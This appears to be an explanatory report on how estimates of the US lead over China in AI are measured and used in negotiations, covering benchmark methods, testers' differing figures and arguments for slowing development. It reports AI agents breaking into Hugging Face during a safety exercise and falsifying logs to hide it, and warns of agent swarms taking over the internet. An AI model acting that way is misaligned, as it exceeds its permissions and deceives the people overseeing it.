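# Disclosing the Assumptions behind AI Capability Estimates Used in Negotiations

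## What an AI capability estimate is and how it enters a negotiation

A capability estimate is a claim, with or without a number, about what an AI system can do now or will be able to do by some date. Examples are "This model can break into an ordinary company network" and "China will have a comparable model by next summer". Governments use such claims when they negotiate which chips one country may sell to another, which AI accidents they should report to each other, or whether both should slow the development of the most capable systems. Many of the claims are based on tests, but a test result does not settle a bargaining position, because two parties can accept the same fact about AI and make opposite demands based on it.

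The claim that the United States is ahead of China, for example, has been used in different arguments. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries could hold talks on AI "because we are in the lead", and he doubted the same talks would happen if China were that far ahead (Avcioglu, *US can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). In November, after President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep the lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, also puts the United States ahead. But he told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA, and he thinks the modest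 results of the September summit may be near the most the relationship can support.

So the same lead is a reason to talk, to guard the advantage while talking, and to expect little from the talks. Neither man says in the reported remarks how long the lead is or what kind of task it applies to.

### Basic terms

In a hypothetical case, two countries, A and B, each have one leading laboratory, and a testing institute gives both laboratories' models the same 200 programming tasks. These tasks form a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks on which testers score models. A benchmark is *held out* if the developers have never had access to the tasks, which matters because a model trained on the answers can score well without having the skill. B's newest model solves 140 of the 200 tasks, or 70%.

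That 70% depends on both the model and the *test setup*, which is everything around the model in the test: the prompt, the tools and software it can use, the amount of text it may generate (its token budget), and whether its safeguards are on or off. With a larger token budget, the same model might solve 160 tasks, so an estimate that gives the score without the setup omits something that can change the score.

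The *frontier* is the set of most capable models that exist at a given time. Estimators have to state whether they count unreleased models. If A's laboratory has a stronger model that only its own staff use, A's government will place A's frontier higher than anyone who relies on public releases does.

An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with enough computing power can run and test it. Suppose B's laboratory publishes its model this way and A's does not. A's government can then test B's model without asking anyone, while B can test A's model only through whatever access A's laboratory allows. This difference affects *verification*, in which one party checks another's claim or compliance by means it does not have to take on trust. A is verifying when it runs its own test on B's published model, but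 B has only a claim if A's laboratory just sends it a score.

A *lead* is the time between one side reaching a level of capability and the other side reaching it. If A's model first scored 70% on a benchmark in January 2026 and B's did so in September, A's lead is eight months at that level on that benchmark. A side can lead by years in chips and by only months in models. In his November interview, Bessent also described the Chinese as "probably many years behind" in their effort to build their own chips. A listener who hears only "years behind" may mistake this for the lead in models and use the wrong figure in a negotiation.

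A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of ten hours completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, though the model itself may need far less time, or more. *Deployment lag* is the time between when a capability first exists and when it has a stated economic or military effect. If a model can first handle routine insurance claims in March 2027, and insurers use it to settle a tenth of their claims by March 2029, the lag for that effect is two years.

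### From a test result to a demand

An estimate used in a negotiation has usually passed through five stages: test results, a lead in months, a forecast date, a date of real-world effect, and a demand. Speakers often skip stages or go from the first to the last in one sentence. Each step adds a new assumption, and the invented case shows where each one enters.

1. From test results to a lead, the added assumption is comparability. Someone has to suppose that both models had equally good setups, that programming tasks stand in for the ability in dispute, and that released models represent each side. If A's laboratory had an unreleased model that scored 70% back in October 2025, the lead is eleven months and not eight. Testers of DeepSeek V4, a Chinese open-weight model, did arrive at different leads.
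2. From a lead to a forecast date, the added assumption is a trend. Say that both governments worry about a model with a time horizon of 160 hours, about a working month, and that A's best model stands at ten hours in September 2026. It needs four doublings (10, 20, 40, 80, 160). If the horizon doubles every four months, A gets there in January 2028; if every seven months, in January 2029. B's date is eight months later in either case, provided that a lead found on one benchmark carries over to time horizons and neither grows nor shrinks.
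3. From a forecast date to a date of real-world effect, the added assumption is about adoption: how long companies, ministries or armed forces take to put the capability to use. On the faster trend A has the capability in January 2028 and B in September 2028. If A's armed forces need two years to field it and B's need one, B gets the military effect first, in September 2029 against January 2030.
4. From effect to demand, the added assumption is about what a party wants and which risks it will accept. A's negotiator may treat eight months as the most that A could afford to slow down, and B's may treat the same eight months as the reason A should slow down first.

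These assumptions differ in what could settle a dispute over them. That B's model solved 140 tasks in a given setup is a measured fact, and a doubter with access to the model can rerun the test. The eight-month lead is calculated from measured facts, but it also depends on a judgement that the two measurements are comparable. January 2028 is a forecast. Evidence, such as whether the trend holds, can make it more or less plausible, but nobody can check the date until it comes. Whether an earlier medical breakthrough is worth a higher risk of a serious accident is a value judgement, which no test result can settle. The fourth step also includes a forecast, since a demand usually depends on how a party expects the other side to respond.

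People often mix these together in ordinary speech. In the May interview, Bessent claimed that the United States leads, said he expected a "step-function jump" in the coming models from Google and OpenAI, and judged that the lead is what makes the talks possible. A test could in principle help assess the first claim, once someone specified what the United States leads in. The forecast could be checked by waiting, given some agreement on what would count as a jump. The judgement about bargaining is a different kind of claim, and a Chinese official could reject it while accepting the other two.

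### The talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, at the eighth round of their trade consultations in the United States. This placed AI within a mechanism built for bargaining over tariffs and investment. China's Ministry of Commerce announced the dialogue on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The US-China AI dialogue opens") that Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the two sides.

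During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the leaders agreed to continue. The White House fact sheet, which Stan quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange by November, and a bilateral channel for communicating about incidents. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports the same two commitments and the same month but calls the technology AI throughout. The White House said that both leaders had agreed on the new name. The name could lead readers to misunderstand a forecast, because researchers generally use "superintelligence" only for systems far beyond human ability. An estimate of when "SI" will arrive would mean almost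 nothing under the fact sheet's usage, in which SI already exists.

Neither government has publicly said what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The specialists VOA interviewed had different thresholds in mind. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge suggested that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

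Any threshold of this kind makes the channel a source of capability estimates, even if the negotiators don't intend it. VOA reports that earlier in the year, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. A government that reported such an event through the channel would tell its rival what its laboratories' models can do, perhaps before their release. Triolo probably had this difficulty in mind when remarking that the channel will last only if the two sides can protect sensitive information.

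Both governments have also stated limits to their dialogue. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China would keep up the exchanges but wanted the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI.

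In prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November, Bessent said that in the next stage the United States expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Of the publicly stated aims, this one comes closest to covering the assumptions behind estimates, since testing practice includes the test setup. It does not extend to exchanging results, so the two governments could compare their testing methods without disclosing what the tests found.

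The Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 proposed a different order of business in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in the November AI dialogue"). The two sides would first agree on how to grade AI risks and what counts as a "major risk", and then decide which incidents each must report, how quickly, and with what information. People connected with the Chinese negotiating side had told 玉渊谭天 that time was very short in September and that the specific questions would be left for November.

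The dispute over chips had sharpened before the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries had objected. At the meeting, Xi called for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI, but Washington had not yet published its own when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how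 that would work or how anyone would monitor it.

The timing of the dialogue round is less certain. VOA had expected it around or during the Shenzhen summit. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The US-China AI dialogue: what to discuss next"), still described it as due that month. Only UDN reported that the two sides had settled on the 27th, and no public account has confirmed that the round took place or what the two sides exchanged. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

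It is also not publicly known whether either government has given the other a capability estimate, in September or since. The official descriptions mention views on risks and benefits. Discussing those in any depth would probably require some description of what the systems can do, but that is an inference, and the description may not have included numbers. Bessent made his statements about the lead in television interviews. Nothing public shows that he repeated them to the Chinese side, or that it responded with a figure of its own.

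Laboratories and governments also bargain over capability estimates, and the laboratory usually holds most of the evidence because it has the unreleased models and its own test results. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to give a low estimate of its dangerous abilities, but a high estimate may serve it better when it wants public money or protection from foreign rivals. Abiri argues that the natural next topic for Washington and Beijing is what developers must do before they release a powerful system, since a channel for sharing information about incidents helps only after something has gone wrong. Triolo argues that such a channel would first require each government to have domestic rules requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without these rules, a government may have little to pass on except what its companies chose to tell it.

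## How testers reach different estimates of the same lead

Estimates of the American lead can differ by half a year even when testers examine the same Chinese model. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and found it about 8 months behind the frontier. CAISI also concluded that V4 would be only about 2 months behind if judged by the test scores DeepSeek had published. DeepSeek's own technical report put the model about 3 to 6 months behind.

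Both of CAISI's figures start from the percentage of tasks that V4 solved. To convert percentages to months, CAISI combines many test results into one score, then compares that score with the scores of earlier American models.

### From answers to a score

CAISI ran V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with a method based on *item response theory*, a statistical technique from exam research. The method treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and uses the answers to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. Models can then be scored on one scale even if they were tested on partly different tasks.

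CAISI uses the simplest version, in which the chance *p* that a model solves a task depends only on the model's ability θ minus the task's difficulty δ:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task if its ability (θ) equals the task's difficulty (δ), and a 73% chance if its ability is one unit higher. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal e^(θ − δ), so a model with a higher θ than another has better odds by the same factor on every task.

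CAISI reports θ on a rescaled range, similar to chess ratings, where 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 scored 800. Opus 4.6 is 199 points above V4, so its odds are about 3 times as high. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4, or 2.3 steps of 200, so its odds are 3^2.3, or about 12.5, times as high as V4's and about 4 times as high as those of Opus 4.6.

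Having 12.5 times the odds of solving each task doesn't mean solving 12.5 times as many tasks. The table shows the chance of success that the formula implies for each of three hypothetical tasks.

| Task | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for V4 | 10% | 25% | 58% |
| Middling for V4 | 50% | 75% | 93% |
| Easy for V4 | 90% | 96% | 99% |

The three models perform almost identically on the easy task. A benchmark full of such tasks will show a small gap between models, however much they differ in ability.

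The estimated lead also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. When CAISI fitted the formula, it gave each of the five domains equal weight and divided that weight equally among the benchmarks in the domain. Three mathematics benchmarks therefore share one fifth of the total, while the only abstract reasoning benchmark and the only cyber benchmark V4 took each get a full fifth. Other weights would be just as easy to defend. For example, a government worried about cyberattacks might count only the cyber domain, while one interested in industrial research might leave it out.

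### From a score to months

To get a lead in months, CAISI plots the scores against release dates and fits one trend line to the American frontier models and another to the Chinese ones. The lead is the horizontal distance between the lines, or how much earlier the American line reached a given score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which evaluates a later Chinese model, explains that a model counts as frontier if it scores higher than every earlier model from its own country. The lines are straight and start with OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model to support reasoning.

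CAISI also gives a simpler comparison that leads to the same answer. V4 performs about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about 8 months old.

How many months a gap in points represents depends on how fast the frontier was improving at the time. If GPT-5 scored near V4's 800, as CAISI's comparison implies, the frontier took six months to gain the 199 points from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, then only eleven weeks to gain another 261 points and reach GPT-5.5. At the slower rate, an error of 100 points in V4's score would change the lead by about three months. CAISI's stated margin of error for V4 is 28 points either way, which would change the lead by less than one month. That is too little to explain the difference between estimates of 2 and 8 months, but the choice of benchmarks can explain it.

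### Three benchmarks that produce most of the gap

These are CAISI's published percentages, with the difference between V4 and Opus 4.6 added. Opus 4.6 is a convenient comparison because DeepSeek's own data showed V4 matching it and one other model, both about two months old at the time.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | V4 minus Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 | −1 |
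| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 74 | −5 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | +2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 | +5 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 | +1 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 | +2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 79 | 63 | 46 | −17 |
| PortBench (software) | 78 | 60 | 44 | −16 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71 | 46 | 32 | −14 |

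V4 averages 0.7 percentage points above Opus 4.6 on the first six benchmarks and 15.7 points below it on the last three. Someone who tested only the first six would call V4 level with a two-month-old American model, which is roughly how CAISI read DeepSeek's data. DeepSeek's report did not include the last three, which make up half of CAISI's weighting for the nine tests V4 took.

One explanation is *contamination*, meaning that V4's training data included questions from the public tests. PortBench is private, and only a few outside parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 tasks that CAISI used, so contamination could help explain why V4 does worse on those two. It explains the cyber result less well, because CAISI's later report lists that benchmark as public.

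A second explanation is that the first six tests have become too easy. GPT-5.5, which CAISI rates far above V4, leads it by an average of only 4 points on those six, compared with 35 points on the other three. A third is that V4 may be weaker at long practical tasks and unfamiliar puzzles than at exam questions. The published percentages fit all three explanations, and some mixture is likely.

### The arguments over CAISI's figure

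CAISI has a good case for its method. It says it committed to the whole suite before seeing any results, so it did not pick the benchmarks where V4 did badly, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to put in its own report. CAISI also used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

Private tests also protect against training a model specifically to do well on popular benchmarks, a milder problem than leaked answers. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes this as standard practice at a remarkable number of laboratories, many of which buy training data for the benchmarks where they are behind. The practice isn't limited to Chinese laboratories, so private tests are a check on American scores too.

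The other side can object that it has to take the results of private tests on trust. DeepSeek, or the Chinese government, can rerun V4 on the public benchmarks but not on PortBench, which CAISI built and has kept private. In May CAISI promised an in-depth description of PortBench and a fuller account of its method. Its page gives a percentage for each benchmark but no task-by-task results, so outsiders can't recompute the score of 800 either. They would have reason to try, because the raw percentages put Opus 4.6's odds of solving a task at no more than twice V4's on any of the nine benchmarks, while the scores imply three times. This needn't be a mistake, since averaging over tasks of mixed difficulty makes odds look closer than they are and the fit covered 16 benchmarks, but nobody outside CAISI can confirm that.

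CAISI is also part of the government whose lead it is measuring. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that the centre probably has its own political agenda, and noted that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap while the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a private benchmarking company, showed a roughly constant one. It isn't clear which way CAISI would lean, since both a long lead and a short one can support an argument for export controls. DeepSeek also has an interest in looking close to the frontier. These interests make the evidence kept private less useful to the other side in a negotiation, though they don't show that either party got its numbers wrong.

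A similar difference appeared two months later with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which were then between three weeks and two months old. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and well below Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software test. The change from 8 months for V4 to 6 for GLM-5.2 isn't good evidence that the lead narrowed, because the two results rest on different tests. The GLM-5.2 results cover four domains instead of five, leaving out ARC-AGI-2, the test on which V4 had done worst against Opus 4.6, and adding a new cyber benchmark.

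### How the test setup changes a score

For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai that instructs the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without the prompt, scores were 5 to 10% lower. The five models in CAISI's results differ by less than 4 points on each of the three mathematics sets, so the prompt had a larger effect than the choice of model.

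The software around the model can also affect the estimate. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in prompt, software and token budget. A hypothetical model might solve 60% of a benchmark's tasks with standard software and 95% with software its developer designed for it. That 35-point difference is more than twice the widest gap between V4 and Opus 4.6 on any of CAISI's nine benchmarks. If testers ran one country's model with its developer's software and the other country's model with standard software, they could create or hide an apparent lead.

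Estimates of the lead also depend on whether models are tested with their safeguards on. In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI tested Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview (an Anthropic model) with their system-level safeguards off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 have the safeguards on. The results therefore describe the most that American models can do, which is useful for comparing what the two countries' laboratories have achieved but not for judging what help an attacker can get today. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tests of writing working attacks on software, and anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. The American lead in cyber would be smaller if it were measured by what an ordinary user can obtain, and on some tasks it might disappear.

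The type of budget testers choose also favours one side or the other. CAISI limited each model to the same number of tokens, the units of text that models read and write, with cheaper kinds of input counting for less. A spending limit would have given different results, because Chinese models cost less per token. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimated that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with the American model Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the Chinese model V4. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4 for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The institute gave each model ten attempts regardless of price, so its results don't show how much the extra attempts would have narrowed the gap.

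### Leads in other domains and between other groups

Most of the other widely quoted figures measure different things. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared countries and found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The average is a useful summary of those three years, but it could be wrong by several months for any particular date.

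A second comparison by Epoch AI sorts models by openness. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 4 months. This gap differs from the lead over China, though people often equate the two because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Alibaba offers some of its Qwen models only through an online service, and Google publishes the parameters of its Gemma models. Epoch's 7-month and 4-month figures cover different groups and periods, so the difference between them doesn't show that China has caught up by 3 months.

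Epoch also puts the open-weight gap at 8 points on its index, which it compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart. An 8-point gap can therefore correspond to a lag of 4 months or about twice that, depending on how many other models came in between, so a negotiator can't convert points to months at a fixed rate.

UK AISI, which measures only cybersecurity, put the lag of leading open-weight models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The lower end of the 4-to-7-month range comes from 70 narrow tasks, each of which tests a skill such as finding a vulnerability or reverse engineering a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4 did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

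The longest estimates come from simulated networks, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. The main one, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. On this test, V4 was therefore more than seven months behind the frontier.

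UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. It also notes that a model may stall because it lacks cyber skill or because it can't keep a long plan going. AISI thinks it has slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

Two testers came close to agreeing on cyber capabilities. CAISI and the British institute ran GLM-5.2 on largely separate sets of tasks, and both found it about level with Opus 4.6. The estimated lag of about four months on short cyber tasks is therefore one of the better-supported numbers here, though it applies to only one Chinese model at one date.

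In October 2026, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at around 3%, the lowest on record. Such a percentage may describe a leaderboard accurately but give little information about the lead in time. A 3% gap amounts to a month if the leader's score rises by 3% in a month, or a year if that rise takes a year. A small percentage gap is also to be expected near the top of a test, where even the best models have few points left to gain.

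### The dispute over Kimi K3

A sharp argument about the lead began on 16 July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, then by far the largest open-weight model. A week earlier, the research firm SemiAnalysis had called Chinese laboratories "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 until early 2027.

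K3 then beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding (building web pages) by the evaluator Arena. The next day, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute published the report "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he argued that the usual estimate of six to eight months no longer held and that the gap was now "something approaching a matter of weeks".

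Evidence supported that reading. K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Early assessments put it level with Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had launched seven weeks earlier.

UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026. They tested K3 on ExploitBench, a public benchmark that gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32.2% and the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious kind of attack lets an intruder run any code on the target. K3 achieved this on none of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the leading models did so on an average of 20.

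K3 also attempted the simulated attack on The Last Ones, reaching step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

Neither result refutes the other. Fedasiuk was talking about general performance, while UK AISI and CAISI tested how well the models could attack computers and did not estimate a lead in months. In their report, they acknowledge that K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench, because Moonshot's hosting allowed only a few tests, and that the US models again ran with their safeguards off.

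Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, pointed out that the institutes did not name the American models. This makes the 76.2% hard to interpret. Two weeks earlier, the best score in CAISI's own ExploitBench results was Mythos Preview's 57.2%. The unnamed models may be newer, or the institutes may have run the test differently; GLM-5.2's score did rise from 21.4% to 24.4% between the two reports. Without the names, readers can't work out how old the American models were when K3 appeared or convert the gap into months.

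People also disagree about why K3 did so much better on general tests than on cyber ones. None of the 35 benchmark results Moonshot had published was in cyber. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Moonshot's competitor Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 465* that K3 might be tuned to benchmarks at some cost to its wider ability. The Decoder suggested *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about cyberattacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn little about them. Michael Kratsios of the White House had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5. But Dean Ball of OpenAI said that distillation could not explain K3's performance, though his company has long blamed distillation for China's progress.

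### Backward-looking and forward-looking leads

Every lead given in months so far has been backward-looking, meaning that it measures how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. A forward-looking lead measures how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated both for K3 and got widely different results.

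By the backward-looking measure, K3 was about 1.5 months behind on Artificial Analysis' index, which fits Fedasiuk's "matter of weeks", but between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index in the same month. Artificial Analysis' index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, and scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness. Epoch uses item response theory, as CAISI does, but also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates models of similar ability.

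The second range understates the uncertainty because it covers only the time between the releases of the American models scoring just below and just above K3. K3's score on Epoch's index was a preliminary 155.5, with a 90% confidence interval from 153.9 to 158.2. That interval runs roughly from Epoch AI's published score for GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, to its score for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. With this uncertainty included, K3's backward-looking lag was between about 3 and 7 months.

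scaling01 also forecast the lead by extending the Chinese trend until it reached the estimated score of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched for selected organisations on 7 April. The trend reached that score in March 2027, giving a lead of 11 months, with a range of roughly 9 to 14. Using the trends of Moonshot or Z.ai alone shortened the lead to about 9 months. Like any linear extrapolation, these forecasts could be wrong if the pace of progress changes.

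The two kinds of lead would be equal if both countries advanced at the same steady pace. When the frontier jumps, the forward-looking lead grows immediately, while the backward-looking one stays the same until the follower nears the level of the jump. Mythos Preview had no effect on K3's backward-looking lag because K3 was far below its level. UK AISI similarly warns that its own estimate of 4 to 7 months doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the recent jumps in cyber ability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Negotiators who want to know how long one side could stop before the other catches up need the forward-looking figure, but testers mostly publish backward-looking ones.

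Estimators also have to decide which date to count a model from. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the launch, although scaling01 notes that this may not have been the same version. Counting from February would lengthen the forward-looking lead from 11 months to more than 12. In May, CAISI avoided the question by comparing only publicly released models.

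Chinese laboratories hold models back as well. Z.ai delayed publishing the parameters of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back more in the summer of 2026, and that this partly explains K3's apparent catch-up. That may be right, but outsiders can't measure how much companies in either country hold back.

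### Estimates in late 2026

K3 held third place on Artificial Analysis' index for only a few weeks. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released stronger models. The ranking doesn't measure how many months K3 was behind the first-place model.

Scores on the index are also hard to compare over time. After GLM-5.3 came out in August, it and K3 both had 60 points, and Anthropic's Opus 5 had 63. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave 65 points for the leading public model, Claude Fable 5.2, and 47 for the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap had grown from 3 points to 18. Stronger American models explain part of the change, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its method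 in the meantime, adding benchmarks on which Chinese models do worse, including one that tracks how often a model makes things up. The best Chinese score fell even though Moonshot had released a newer model, so the new method must account for a good deal of the change, though the two published gaps don't show how much.

Tom's Hardware also collected the newest estimates of the lead in months. In September, Mozilla put open-weight models 3 to 6 months behind the frontier. Epoch put the gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 6 to 7 months. The article's headline figure, up to 9 months, is a projection of what may happen if tighter American rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation slow Chinese laboratories. No tester has measured a 9-month gap between these models. Only Epoch's figure compares two named models, and Fable 5.2 had already overtaken the American one,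 Claude Opus 5.5, as the strongest public model.

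## How one agreed lead supports opposite demands

Suppose the testers settled their differences and both governments accepted that the United States was eight months ahead. An American negotiator could still use that figure to argue for slowing down at once, for lengthening the lead before slowing, or for slowing only if China does too.

People already draw opposite conclusions from almost the same number. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." The non-profit 80,000 Hours quotes him in *China's AI runs on American chips* and puts the gap at about six and a half months. But it argues that China could not have stayed so close without American help, and that a slowdown is therefore less dangerous than people like Sacks suppose.

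### The lead as a limit on slowing down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. Second, the break-in at Hugging Face had persuaded him that a large group of agents could do great harm if it were more capable and disregarded its instructions in the same way. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

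He saw little point in slowing down when campaigners proposed it in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about these dangers. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on making AI systems behave as intended. Companies would keep training models during that time but take longer over safeguards, and outside evaluators would check the results.

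His plan has three steps, which need not follow in strict order. First, companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic has promised to do whatever its rivals decide. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

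The lead matters most if the democracies slow down without China. Amodei wrote that how far they can slow down "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", because Chinese projects that had not slowed would otherwise pull ahead. On this view, a country eight months ahead can take an extra month over safety tests without falling behind, but a country level with its rival can't. Amodei therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making chips.

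### How long a lead lasts

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a lead can buy. Say that both countries have been advancing at the same speed, and count capability in months of progress at that speed. The leader then slows to a fraction *r* of its old speed, while the rival carries on as before. Each month the rival gains 1 − *r* months of progress on the leader, so a lead of *L* months lasts for

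*T* = *L* / (1 − *r*)

At half speed, a lead of 8 months lasts 16 months and a lead of 4 months lasts 8.

If the rival doesn't slow down, a lead of *L* months lets the leader delay reaching any given level of capability by at most *L* months, whatever speed it chooses. At half speed, an eight-month lead lasts 16 months, but the leader makes 8 months of progress in that time, so the delay is at most 8 months. At three-quarter speed, the lead lasts 32 months, in which the leader makes 24 months of progress, and the maximum delay is again 8 months. Although 16 months is within the extra year or two that Amodei wants, the delay falls at least four months short of his target.

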